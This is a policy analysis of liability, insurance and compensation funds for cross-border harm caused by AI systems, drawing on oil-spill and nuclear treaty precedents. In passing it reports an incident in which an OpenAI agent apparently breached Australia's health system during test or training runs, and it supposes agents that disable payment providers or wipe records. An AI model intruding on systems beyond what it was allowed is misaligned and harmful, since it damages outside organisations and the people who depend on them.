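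A second European law, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of the claimants that the directive leaves out. This AI Liability Directive covered claims based on fault under national law. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, and it would have let claimants seek evidence about high-risk systems. A job applicant rejected by a biased system might have relied on it, and so might a business. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so these claimants depend on national rules that differ between countries.

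### Suing in the United States

A foreign victim can sue an American developer where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, which for most of the leading companies means Delaware or California. Victims may prefer American courts because lawyers there often work for a share of the award and claimants can demand a company's internal documents before trial.

The company can answer that the case belongs in the victim's own country. The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), which concerned Scottish passengers killed in an air crash in Scotland. Their representative had sued the American manufacturers in the United States, where strict liability was available, while Scottish law at the time required proof of negligence. The court held that this difference was no reason to keep the case. A victim sent home may win there and then have to bring the judgment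 back to the company's country for enforcement, as the Nicaraguan banana workers tried to do.

If the case stays in America, the claimant can argue negligence or product liability. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let both kinds of claim go ahead against Character.ai, whose chatbot a mother blamed for her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided who must pay. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Character.ai has since filed for bankruptcy. A foreign claimant who spent years getting into an American court could easily find the defendant insolvent by the end of the case.

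Purely financial loss is harder to recover. After a gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not sue in negligence for lost income alone. By the same reasoning, a Kenyan shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent disabled its payment provider would probably have no negligence claim in California. A federal computer crime statute lets victims of an intrusion recover the cost of responding to it, even if their computers are abroad. But the statute generally requires intentional access, which raises the difficulty that Hattie described in Australia.

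### Washington's position in autumn 2026

The US administration says that developers are responsible but has not said under which law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had set up five days earlier, told companies to disclose incidents at once and "remedy any and all harm". Its head, Jay Clayton, said on television, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026).

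Clayton said the task force had told Anthropic to assist the organisations concerned and patch their systems. He did not mention money. The leading companies signed a White House accord on safety in September, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The task force is still considering whether and how existing liability laws apply. It has since urged agencies to be more lenient with companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This seems to concern regulators' penalties, so it would not stop a victim from suing.

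Lawyers doubt that existing law is adequate for these claims. Eastland reports few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue AI agent or how careful a developer has to be. The developer and the customer both shape what the agent does, so each can blame the other.

### Claims between governments

Australia could in theory claim against the United States itself, but only by showing that the US government had directed or controlled OpenAI's conduct, or had failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. The United States won compensation from Canada in a similar way after fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State. Canada agreed in 1935 to pay $350,000, and a tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. The tribunal existed only because Canada had agreed to it. The United States would have to agree too, because it withdrew its general consent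 to be sued at the International Court of Justice in 1985.

A government may also decide not to pursue a claim to avoid a dispute with another government. The US government was already angry about Australia's social media ban for under-16s and its levies on platforms that carry news, as TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports. But Australia had leverage over OpenAI that an ordinary victim lacks, because the company was a partner in a planned data centre awaiting government clearance.

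### What insurers will cover

The largest AI developers could face claims of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to insurers quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it doesn't exist.

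Most existing insurance cover for AI risk is unintended. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither include nor exclude it. Insurers have now begun to exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 the body that writes standard American policy forms published optional exclusions that remove injury and property damage caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy, which covers harm to outsiders (National Law Review, *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*). Many leading insurers have filed to adopt the exclusions, although some say they have no immediate plan to use them. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called such exclusions a backward step and will advise clients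 to use other insurers.

The spread of exclusions probably matters less for OpenAI, which could pay a moderate claim itself, than for the thousands of smaller companies that build products on its models. If their insurers exclude AI, a single large claim could bankrupt them.

Victims with their own insurance are in a better position. According to the law firm Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, and may pay for repairs and lost business. The developer's own cyber policy is much less likely to pay for harm to outsiders. Many cyber policies exclude state-sponsored attacks, so victims could face the same argument about war that left Omani claimants without help from the oil fund. People in poorer countries are less likely to have a cyber policy.

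### Which losses fall through

The table applies these rules to some invented cases.

| Loss | What the victim can use | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A paid AI product injures someone in Spain | Product Liability Directive | Compensation, if the maker or its importer is solvent |
| A known developer's agent costs a foreign ministry $200,000 in repairs | Negotiation, or a suit in its own courts | Payment, if the ministry insists |
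| An agent's error costs 50,000 people abroad $300 each | Ordinary suits, or a class action where one is available | Few would sue alone |
| A failure at one developer causes $40 billion of damage in several countries | Claims on the developer's assets and limited insurance | Part payment after years in court |
| An agent that nobody can trace wipes a hospital's records | The hospital's own insurance | Nothing beyond the policy |
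| A criminal abroad misuses a downloaded open-weight model | A claim against the criminal | Usually nothing |

Existing law works reasonably well when the loss is modest, the source is known, and the defendant is solvent and within the courts' reach. The Medicare incident meets these conditions, so it is a poor argument for a fund. OpenAI could easily cover Australia's costs and was keen to repair relations with the government.

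Even so, the case shows how much victims depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI found the breach by searching records of "billions" of test and training runs, and then chose to report it. A smaller operator might not have had the records, and a dishonest one would not have reported the breach. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The developer cannot see what such a model does, and the person running it may be anonymous, as the owner of the *Gulfstream* was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects powerful open-source models to bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", although he has a commercial interest in saying so.

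No very large loss has happened yet, but executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the possibility of a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, according to an Axios report that Kahn cites. If the damage came to $5 billion, a $50 million policy would cover 1% of it. The rest would have to come from the developer's own assets, and its shares and goodwill might be worth far less after such an attack.

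### The case for trying ordinary liability first

Bessent and Sacks's preference for existing law, which they expressed about American regulation, is also a good argument against an international fund. Nobody has yet identified a foreign victim of AI who had a sound claim and went unpaid. No court has yet decided a case under the new European rules. Anyone designing a fund now would have to guess the size of the losses, the number of claimants and the kind of harm, and a treaty is hard to amend once states have joined it. A fund could also reduce safety, because a developer that pays a modest levy might take less care than one that fears ruinous damages, at least if the fund had no right of recourse against the developer.

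The argument for relying on courts instead of a fund is mostly right for small, traceable losses. If courts in Europe and America can handle those, a fund would add cost and delay without benefit. The argument is less convincing for losses that no defendant can pay for or that nobody can trace, because more experience with lawsuits will not identify the owner of an anonymous agent.

Waiting also has risks. The oil fund came too late for the coasts that the *Torrey Canyon* polluted, and the treaty on chemical cargoes will have taken 31 years to enter into force. AI developers release new models every few months. A sceptic who wants to see a failure first should at least accept preparatory work, such as incident reports that foreign victims can see and use, and should say what would count as a failure. A good example would be a foreign victim with a strong claim who loses because the developer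 is bankrupt, no court will take the case or nobody can find out who ran the system.

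## Choosing the kind of scheme: insurance, national fund or international fund

An international fund is one way to pay for harm that lawsuits leave uncompensated. Other proposals for AI include compulsory insurance, government guarantees and no-fault funds for one country or for the EU. A scheme for cross-border harm should pay quickly, reach victims in other countries and leave developers with a reason to be careful. Governments also have to be willing to adopt it.

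### Compulsory insurance for developers

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, said in November 2025 that AI companies should have to buy "nuclear-style insurance", according to a Financial Times report that Tran cites. Nuclear reactor operators are typically strictly liable for accidents and must insure against them. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) adapts this model to AI, proposing that the developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance.

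Trout expects insurers to make developers safer. An insurer loses money when its client causes harm, so it has a reason to study the risk, inspect the client and charge more for carelessness. There is some historical support for this. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical fire hazards, and that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after insurance against such injuries had become compulsory. But machines also improved over those years, so insurance probably explains only part of the fall in injuries.

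Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce risk. A post for the Institute for Law & AI quotes and disputes their argument. Their doubt is reasonable because insurers usually base premiums on past claims, and AI changes too fast for that. Trout and colleagues say the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. They would therefore base premiums partly on tests of the AI system, much as cyber insurers can use the results of a simulated break-in.

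Some risks cannot be insured at any price. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the usual conditions for insurance, which include chance losses, a limit on the largest possible loss and a premium both sides can accept. A very large AI disaster would fail at least the second condition. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a system that kills a million people, an event that would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible policy.

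Catastrophe bonds could add to the money available for compensation. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes how a developer would issue one through a separate legal entity, which holds the investors' money as collateral. The developer pays the investors regular interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral for payouts, and the investors lose that amount. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their licence.

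Investors in catastrophe bonds hand over the money in advance, so it could be available soon after a disaster. But they want a high return for the risk, and Trout and colleagues estimate that these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

Even with compulsory insurance, foreign victims would have to prove the developer's liability in a court that will hear the case, unless the insurer settles. If nobody can trace the agent that caused the harm, the victim has no policy to claim on. A country can also require insurance only from developers within its jurisdiction.

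### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers for that promise. Trout argues that taxpayers already carry this risk, because no government could credibly refuse to help after a major disaster, so the state may as well collect a fee for it.

Every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run, based on the computing power used and the estimated risk. Trout wants to avoid the crude pricing of the American nuclear scheme, which multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate. An operator could lower that fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running it more safely.

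To estimate the risk, the government would regularly ask experts, including developers, how likely a model of a given size is to cause a given disaster. Developers know most about their systems but have a reason to play down the danger. Trout's solution is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 30% of the experts put the risk at one in a hundred, and the typical prediction was that 20% would. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or about 0.41. If only 10% had given it, it would score about −0.69. People tend to expect others to share their view, so respondents should expect their own honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Honesty is therefore their best strategy as long as they expect most of the others to be honest.

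A developer could still gain more from a lower fee than from a good score. Trout suggests raising the rewards, ignoring a developer's own estimates when setting its fee, making sure that most respondents are independent, and imposing heavy fines for collusion. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would fund safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many backers. Under the standard matching formula, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets $16 million in total, while one that receives $4 million from a single developer gets no extra money. This might improve safety, but money spent on research cannot pay victims, so a large disaster would still fall mainly on the treasury.

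A government guarantee can also create moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care because someone else will pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that poorly designed guarantees make it severe. Trout and colleagues report evidence of it in the American terrorism insurance programme, which they describe as a straight subsidy. Trout's fee is meant to prevent moral hazard, but that depends on a good estimate of a disaster that has never happened.

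The politics are unfavourable, at least in Washington. In September 2026 Bessent told CNBC that the government would not take on the AI companies' liability (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He was objecting to free protection, whereas developers would pay for theirs under Trout's scheme. Voters may not see much difference, especially if American taxpayers had to compensate people in Australia or Kenya.

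### Layers of private, industry and state money

Trout and colleagues combine these ideas in what insurers call a coverage tower, in which private insurers would pay first, then an insurer owned by the AI companies, and then governments. They think private markets could bear a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. They do not fix the size of each layer. If private insurers covered the first $10 billion and the companies' insurer the next $20 billion, for example, governments would pay the last $10 billion of a $40 billion loss.

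A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, such as Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures American nuclear operators. Members of a mutual pay for each other's accidents, so each has a reason to check that the others are careful. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, add that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. They want a mutual to enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents.

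A proposal in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, would go further and make the leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. It is modelled on the American state associations through which insurers pay the claims of a failed competitor's customers. Joint liability is probably better for victims than a mutual alone, because members of a mutual can agree to exclude a risk.

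Trout and colleagues advise ordinary insurers to exclude losses caused by failures at the model provider for now, because three companies provide the underlying model for more than 80% of AI deployments and a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. If such a failure harmed a hospital's patients, the hospital's insurer could refuse to pay. The mutual and the state guarantee that might cover these losses are still only proposals. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

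The tower would provide more money than a single policy, but foreign victims would have the same difficulty getting it. They would still have to establish who was liable, and the government at the top would have to decide whether to pay for harm to foreigners.

### A no-fault fund for one country or the EU

A no-fault fund pays on proof of injury and causation, without deciding who was to blame. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes such funds for cases that courts handle badly. The law often limits liability to foreseeable harm, and some AI systems behave in ways that nobody could foresee. Other cases are too complex or expensive to litigate.

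One proposal is modelled on the guarantee schemes that repay depositors when a bank fails. Each sector, such as health care, would have its own fund under its existing regulator. Membership would be compulsory, because otherwise the riskiest companies would be the most likely to join. Companies would pay in advance, and riskier ones would pay more. Victims would file a claim with the fund, and those who accepted its award would give up the right to sue.

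In 2021 Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought a shock large enough to exhaust the funds was very unlikely, so they saw little need to charge companies again after a disaster. That view is harder to defend now that AI executives are planning for a major cyberattack. A fund that collects money in advance needs either a very large reserve or the right to collect more later, which the oil Funds have.

The legal scholar Nynke Vellinga has proposed a fund for the whole EU. It would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised mental injury caused by AI systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. Victims would not have to prove that the system was defective, which can be slow and difficult. One official would decide simple claims for injuries on a published list, and a panel of three would decide the harder ones. Ordinary liability law would continue to govern property damage and financial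 loss.

The companies that develop high-risk systems would pay for the fund. If the developer is outside the EU, its European distributor would pay instead. The fund would therefore treat cross-border harm to EU residents much like any other harm. However, a foreign chatbot may have no European distributor, a problem that also arises under the Product Liability Directive. The AI Act also classifies systems largely by their intended use, so the fund might not cover a general-purpose agent that unexpectedly hurts someone.

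New Zealand has had a broader scheme since 1974. It compensates people for accidental injuries in the country, whatever the cause, and in return bars them from suing for compensatory damages. Someone injured there by an AI system run from California would generally be covered, even if nobody could identify the operator. But the money comes from levies on groups such as New Zealand's employers, workers and motorists, so the foreign developer contributes nothing and has no financial reason to take more care.

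Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that no-fault schemes encourage carelessness and often pay only part of a loss. They note that a right of recourse against the company at fault helps, but slows the scheme because someone has to investigate. Victims need not wait for this, however. The oil Fund is paying people harmed by the *Marine Honour* spill while it pursues the dredger's owner.

A national fund is easier to set up than an EU one. The European Commission could not get agreement even on its AI Liability Directive, and the new Product Liability Directive allows national schemes.

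### Pooling between states

Tran compares vaccine injury schemes, the International Monetary Fund's response to financial crises, nuclear liability and environmental agreements. The vaccine schemes come closest to what someone harmed by AI from another country needs, because they covered people in war zones and in countries with weak courts, without requiring proof of fault. Tran concludes that AI will probably need strict liability, channelling, pooled funds and risk-sharing between states, but does not propose a specific institution because the political obstacles are too great, especially the rivalry between the United States and China. States with little AI industry might also ask why they should help pay for risks taken elsewhere, as countries without reactors have asked about nuclear power.

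Tran mainly objects to using public money. Governments had good reason to support vaccines, which protect everyone, but private companies develop AI largely for profit. If states cover the damage, the public bears the losses while companies keep the gains. Companies may then take more risks, and countries may compete to offer the loosest rules. Tran sees a stronger case for public money when a government is closely involved in the activity or benefits directly, for example by deploying the system itself.

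A levy on the industry largely answers this objection, because AI companies could finance a fund as oil companies do. But careful companies would pay for careless ones unless the fund had a right of recourse against them or a levy that rose with risk. Governments would still face pressure to pay for damage above the fund's ceiling.

AI has far fewer large companies than oil to share the cost of a fund. If a handful of developers paid most of an AI levy and one of them caused a disaster that bankrupted it, the fund would lose a major contributor just when it needed the money. The remaining companies might be able to pay, but they would want a say in how their competitors behave.

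### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Speed of payment | Reach across borders | Effect on developers' care | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Slow if the developer disputes liability | Weak without a court that will hear the case | Good if premiums follow risk | Fair; one country can act alone |
| State as last resort | Slow, for the same reason | Depends on one government's willingness to pay foreigners | Depends on the accuracy of the fee | Poor in the United States |
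| Layered cover | Slow, but with more money available | Weak, as with insurance | Good if companies inspect each other | Fair for the private layers, poor for the state's |
| National or EU no-fault fund | Fast for simple injuries | Good for residents hurt from abroad, none for people elsewhere | Weak without recourse or a risk-based levy | Fair for one country, harder for the EU |
| International fund | Faster than suing abroad, but often more than a year | Good among member states | Weak without recourse or a risk-based levy | Poor at present |

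A designer can combine these schemes. In the oil regime, compulsory insurance pays first and an international fund pays second, and the same order would suit AI. The developer's insurer would have a reason to demand safety, and the fund would pay when the insurer could not or when the developer was unknown.

### Which losses need an international fund

Compulsory insurance would cover most modest losses caused by a known, solvent developer, so these losses do not need a fund. A rule letting foreign victims claim directly from the insurer would help more than a new international body. A national no-fault fund, where one exists, is usually the better choice for physical injuries. The victim can apply at home, and the fund can spend more time and money pursuing the foreign developer than an individual could. People in countries without such a fund would need an international one.

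The case for an international fund is much stronger when one failure causes losses in several countries and the total exceeds the developer's assets and insurance. Each national scheme would protect its own residents, and the developer's home government would probably help its own citizens first. An international fund could pay every victim the same share of their losses.

Harm from an AI agent that nobody can trace is also a good candidate for an international fund. EU law deals with a similar problem in road accidents by requiring each country to have a body that pays the victims of unidentified or uninsured vehicles. In Germany, motor insurers help to fund this body according to their share of the vehicles on the road. That works because every country has motor insurers to charge. Most countries have no large AI developer, so a levy on local developers would raise very little. An international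 fund could collect from companies in the United States or China and pay victims in Trinidad, much as Indian and Japanese oil importers are paying for the *Gulfstream* spill.

A fund is a poor remedy for diffuse harms, such as biased decisions across a whole society or the gradual loss of reliable information, because claimants could rarely show how much they had lost or which system was responsible. Regulation is a better response. No scheme can pay for human extinction or the collapse of the states that back it. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that catastrophic risks call for licensing and testing in advance, because insurance and compensation funds assume that money can make up for the harm afterwards.

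Criminal misuse of AI is harder to assign to a scheme, because insurers struggle to price it and the developer of an open-weight model may have no control over what a criminal does with it. Some countries, including the Netherlands, already compensate victims of violent crime from public money. An international fund could do something similar for AI, but the companies paying the levy would object to covering strangers' crimes.

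## Defining the harm that is covered

A treaty's definition of harm determines whether its fund pays for losses such as those from a third party's crime, a hotel's cancelled bookings or a polluted marsh. It also determines most of what the fund costs. For example, after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spain's Supreme Court put the losses at €1,439 million, according to the IOPC Funds (2022). Of this, €554 million was for moral damage, such as distress, and for harm to nature itself, and the court held that the 1992 Fund owed none of it. The limits then in force left only about €171.5 million for all other claims, so claimants in the Spanish case were due 15.22% of their losses.

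If the €554 million had also counted, fishers and hotel owners would have been due perhaps nine or ten cents in the euro. The wider definition would have reduced their awards without costing contributors more, because the Fund had already reached its ceiling. In a smaller spill, the Fund pays every admissible loss in full, so each extra category of loss increases the levy on contributors.

### What the oil and nuclear treaties cover

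The 1992 oil treaties, reprinted in the IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), define "pollution damage" as loss or damage that contamination from escaped oil causes outside the ship. The definition includes the cost of reasonable measures to prevent or limit the pollution, and any damage those measures cause. A government can claim for such measures even if no oil escapes, provided the threat of pollution damage was grave and imminent.

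The 1963 Vienna Convention on nuclear liability named only death, injury and property damage, and left other losses to national law. In 1997 states adopted a longer list of covered harms in the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (CSC), an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treaty that tops up compensation for nuclear accidents.

| Loss | Oil (1992) | Nuclear (1997) |
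|---|---|---|
| Death and injury | Covered if contamination caused it | Covered |
| Damage to property | Covered | Covered |
| Income lost because the claimant's property was damaged | Covered | If the court's own law allows |
| Income lost without property damage | Covered if closely linked to the contamination | If the court's own law allows |
| Restoring the environment | Reasonable measures, taken or planned | The same, if the harm is significant and the court's own law allows |
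| Harm to nature that nobody repairs | Not covered | Not listed |
| Preventive measures | Covered | If the court's own law allows |

Under the CSC, normally only the courts of the country where the accident happened can hear claims, so that country's law determines whether a farmer across the border is compensated for economic loss. The oil Funds' member states want the rules interpreted the same way everywhere, and they have agreed common criteria in the IOPC Funds' *Claims Manual* (2019). Governments can accept the nuclear approach more easily because each keeps its own law, but the oil approach probably suits AI better, since one faulty system could harm people in many countries at once.

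The oil criteria also keep awards close to the money lost. A claimant whose two-year-old fishing net would have lasted three years in total gets a third of the price of a new one. The Fund pays no punitive damages and rejects claims that value environmental harm with a theoretical model.

### The fisherman, the hotel and the laundry

Pure economic loss is income lost by someone whose own property is undamaged. Courts often refuse to compensate it, as California's did after the gas leak near Los Angeles. The oil Fund compensates some of it and has had to decide which losses to exclude.

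A fisherman whose nets are covered in oil has a simple claim for the nets and for the fishing he misses while they are cleaned. If his nets stay clean but his usual fishing ground is polluted, he has a pure economic loss. The Fund can still pay him if he cannot fish elsewhere.

A hotel beside a polluted public beach can also claim for income it loses when guests stay away. The Fund considers how close the business is to the pollution, how much it depends on the affected coast, whether it could find other customers, and how far it forms part of the local economy. A hotel that caters mainly to business travellers has a weaker claim, and income from housing clean-up crews reduces a hotel's loss.

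Under the IOPC Funds' *Guidelines for presenting claims in the tourism sector* (2019), a claim for income lost after an oil spill fails if any other organisation stands between the claimant and the tourist. A laundry that washes a hotel's sheets therefore normally gets nothing, though it might lose as large a share of its income as the hotel does. The rule is looser for fishing, where suppliers of fuel and ice can qualify if their link to the contamination is close enough. It is hard to see why an ice seller deserves more than a laundry, but the Fund has to limit claims somewhere, and the tourism rule at least makes the limit clear to claimants.

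English judges faced the same problem after the *Sea Empress* spilled 72,000 tonnes of crude oil off Wales in 1996. A company in Devon had contracts to buy whelks from eight Welsh boats and processed them for a Korean buyer who would accept no other kind. After a fishing ban that lasted from February to August, it claimed more than £600,000. Steamship Mutual's *Oil Pollution Compensation Claims* (2003) explains that the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in 2003 as "secondary economic loss", because the company bought whelks already landed and worked far from the polluted water. The judges admitted that the line was difficult to draw, but thought the scheme would be unworkable if everyone who would have been better off without the spill could claim.

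### Causes that cancel a claim

The oil and nuclear treaties both exclude war, civil war and insurrection, but they treat natural disasters differently. After an exceptional storm, a tanker's owner may owe nothing, but the oil Fund still pays. The CSC's international money only supplements what a reactor operator is liable for, so victims cannot claim it if the operator is not liable. The CSC's Annex, which sets the rules for members outside the older nuclear treaties, exempts the operator from liability after a grave and exceptional natural disaster unless national law provides otherwise.

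As with oil, sabotage in peacetime does not defeat a nuclear claim, because the CSC's Annex leaves the reactor operator liable.

### Where the damage happens, and when

The oil treaties apply to damage in a member state's territory, territorial sea or exclusive economic zone, which can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast. The ship's flag and the owner's nationality do not matter, so the Fund could pay for damage from the *Gulfstream*, which had no known flag.

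The CSC is stricter than the oil rule because it also requires the reactor to be in a member state. An AI fund with a similar rule would be almost useless unless the United States and China joined, since most large developers are there. Under the oil rule, a clinic in a member state could claim regardless of where the system was run.

But the location of digital damage is not always obvious. Suppose an AI agent deletes a Ghanaian clinic's records from a data centre in Ireland. It is sensible to treat the damage as occurring in Ghana, where the clinic's patients are. The CSC is a partial precedent, since it covers some damage at sea according to the victim's nationality and lets states treat their permanent residents as nationals.

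Oil claimants must go to court within three years of the damage and six years of the incident, or lose their rights. Nuclear law allows more time for injuries that appear slowly, up to 30 years under a 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention. An AI fund would need a similar allowance because some harm, like the Medicare intrusion, goes unnoticed at first. An agent could also leave a weakness in a system that nobody finds for years. The short limit should run from the date when the victim could reasonably have known of the harm, with a longer final limit to protect contributors.

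### The dispute over offshore drilling

A working group of the Comité Maritime International (CMI), a federation of national maritime law associations, is drafting a treaty on pollution from offshore oil and gas. The treaty covers only damage outside the state that authorised the drilling, because governments refused in 2015 to have the IMO regulate activity they considered a domestic matter. Måns Jacobsson, a former Director of the IOPC Funds, accepted that limit. But in comments quoted in the CMI's *Second Half Year Report Offshore Activities IWG 2023* (2023), he pointed out the odd result that the operator's compulsory insurance under the treaty could not be used to compensate victims in the authorising state. An AI fund limited to cross-border harm would have the same problem, because it would compensate a Canadian but not an American harmed by the same failure by an American company.

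The CMI's working group on offshore activities could not agree on a definition of pollution damage. According to its *Half Yearly Report of the Offshore Activities IWG 2023* (2023), the majority wants to compensate environmental and other non-economic damage. It argues that a drilling complex can do far more harm than a single ship, and that recent UN agreements already provide for restoring the sea. Jacobsson and two others want to follow the oil treaties. They fear that there would be political opposition, that environmental harm would be difficult to measure, and that there would be too little money for people who have lost income.

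Jorge Radovich, the group's chair and the report's author, belongs to the majority and calls the minority's objections unsupported, but the *Prestige* case supports at least the objection about money. The CMI's later *Brief Comment on the Background and Current Status of the Draft Convention*, by Radovich, describes the majority's aim as covering "restoration". The oil treaties already provide compensation for reasonable restoration, so the two sides may be closer than they sound. They probably disagree mainly over harm that nobody can repair. Jacobsson offered to prepare a combined draft but had not finished it when Radovich wrote. The working group still existed in 2025, with both men as members (CMI (2025)).

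### Choices for an AI fund

Under Vellinga's limit to death and injury, Australia could claim nothing for the Medicare intrusion. The oil rules suggest a compromise in which a fund pays the reasonable cost of restoring data and systems but puts no notional value on the data. The overnight work by Australia's security analysts would qualify, since the oil Fund pays a share of public employees' normal salaries during a clean-up. The cost of moving the portal to a newer platform probably would not qualify, because the oil Fund pays for repairs but not improvements.

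Claims for income lost because of an AI failure are better judged by whether the claimant directly used the system that failed. A shop could then claim if an AI agent disabled its payment provider, but the shop's wholesaler could not. Distance from the coast, which can help in judging claims after an oil spill, does not help with AI failures.

**A minimum size.** In the earlier example of an agent's error that costs 50,000 people $300 each, a minimum of $500 per claim would exclude all of them. A minimum of $10 million per incident would include them, because together they lost $15 million. Trout would set a much higher bar and reserve the developer's special liability for a "critical AI occurrence", meaning an event that causes a catastrophe or easily could have. A minimum per incident also depends on what counts as one incident. Oil and nuclear law count a series of events with the same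 origin as one. Under that rule, if a flaw in one model caused $20,000 of damage through each of 1,000 products, the total of $20 million would pass the minimum, but all the victims would share one ceiling.

The oil precedent favours compensating victims of criminal misuse and then seeking to recover the money from the criminal. State-sponsored hacking is a harder case because it is common in peacetime and difficult to prove. If the fund's war exclusion covered all of it, the fund could refuse many claims by blaming a foreign government. The exclusion should apply only to attacks during an armed conflict, and the fund should have to prove that such an attack caused the damage.

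Disinformation does slow, diffuse harm, and few people could prove a loss from it. The oil Fund pays for targeted marketing campaigns that reassure tourists or seafood buyers after a spill. An AI fund could similarly pay a health ministry to correct a specific false story, without trying to put a monetary value on the public's lost trust.

When a person uses AI to harm someone, a reasonable compromise is to cover the harm only if AI did a substantial part of what caused it. If any use of AI were enough, the fund would have to compensate the victims of a fraudster who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email. If the system had to act entirely on its own, most crimes committed with AI would be excluded. For mixed causes, the Annex to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC) treats other damage from the same accident as nuclear if the two cannot reasonably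 be separated. An AI fund should apply a similar rule only after the claimant has shown that AI did a substantial part of what caused the harm. Otherwise, as AI spreads, the fund could end up paying for much ordinary crime.

The treaty must also define an AI system. The CMI group had a similar argument over how to define "craft", its treaty's term for the equipment covered. Radovich proposed a long list based partly on American law, while Jacobsson preferred one sentence about the equipment's purpose and warned against copying a single country's definition. A short definition by purpose is better for AI, because a list of current systems would soon be out of date.

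### Five invented incidents

The table compares two possible definitions. The narrow one covers death and injury from an AI system that nobody was using to do harm. The broad one adds repairs to property and data, income lost by direct users, preventive measures, and crimes in which AI did a substantial part of the work. Both exclude harm from war and losses that cannot be measured. In every case in the table, the system is run from another country, all the victims are in member states, and there is no minimum size for the harm.

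| Incident | Losses | Narrow definition pays | Broad definition pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital system in Chile miscalculates insulin doses | $20m for injured patients; $3m in income the hospital loses while it closes the ward | $20m | $23m |
| An agent deletes the bookings of 400 hotels in Portugal | $1m to restore data; $6m in lost bookings; $0.5m lost by the hotels' laundries | Nothing | $7m |
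| A gang uses an open-weight model to break into a water utility in Ghana | $9m for people who fall ill; $4m in repairs | Nothing | $13m |
| An army uses AI to disable a neighbour's power grid during a war | $900m | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI-written stories about a vaccine circulate in Kenya for a year | $200m in extra illness, estimated from a model; $2m for a correction campaign | Nothing | $2m |
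| Total | $1,145.5m | $20m | $45m |

The broad definition costs more than twice as much as the narrow one, but the war exclusion affects the total far more than the choice of definition does. Without the exclusion, the broad total would be $945 million. A minimum of $10 million per incident would save only $9 million, by removing the Portuguese hotels and the Kenyan campaign.

The Ghanaian case is the hardest. If the gang had used the model only to translate its ransom note, the fund would pay nothing even under the broad definition, although the same people would be just as ill. Ghana would have to look after them itself or find the gang. A fund for AI harm cannot avoid such results without covering all cross-border crime.

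## Deciding who is liable first

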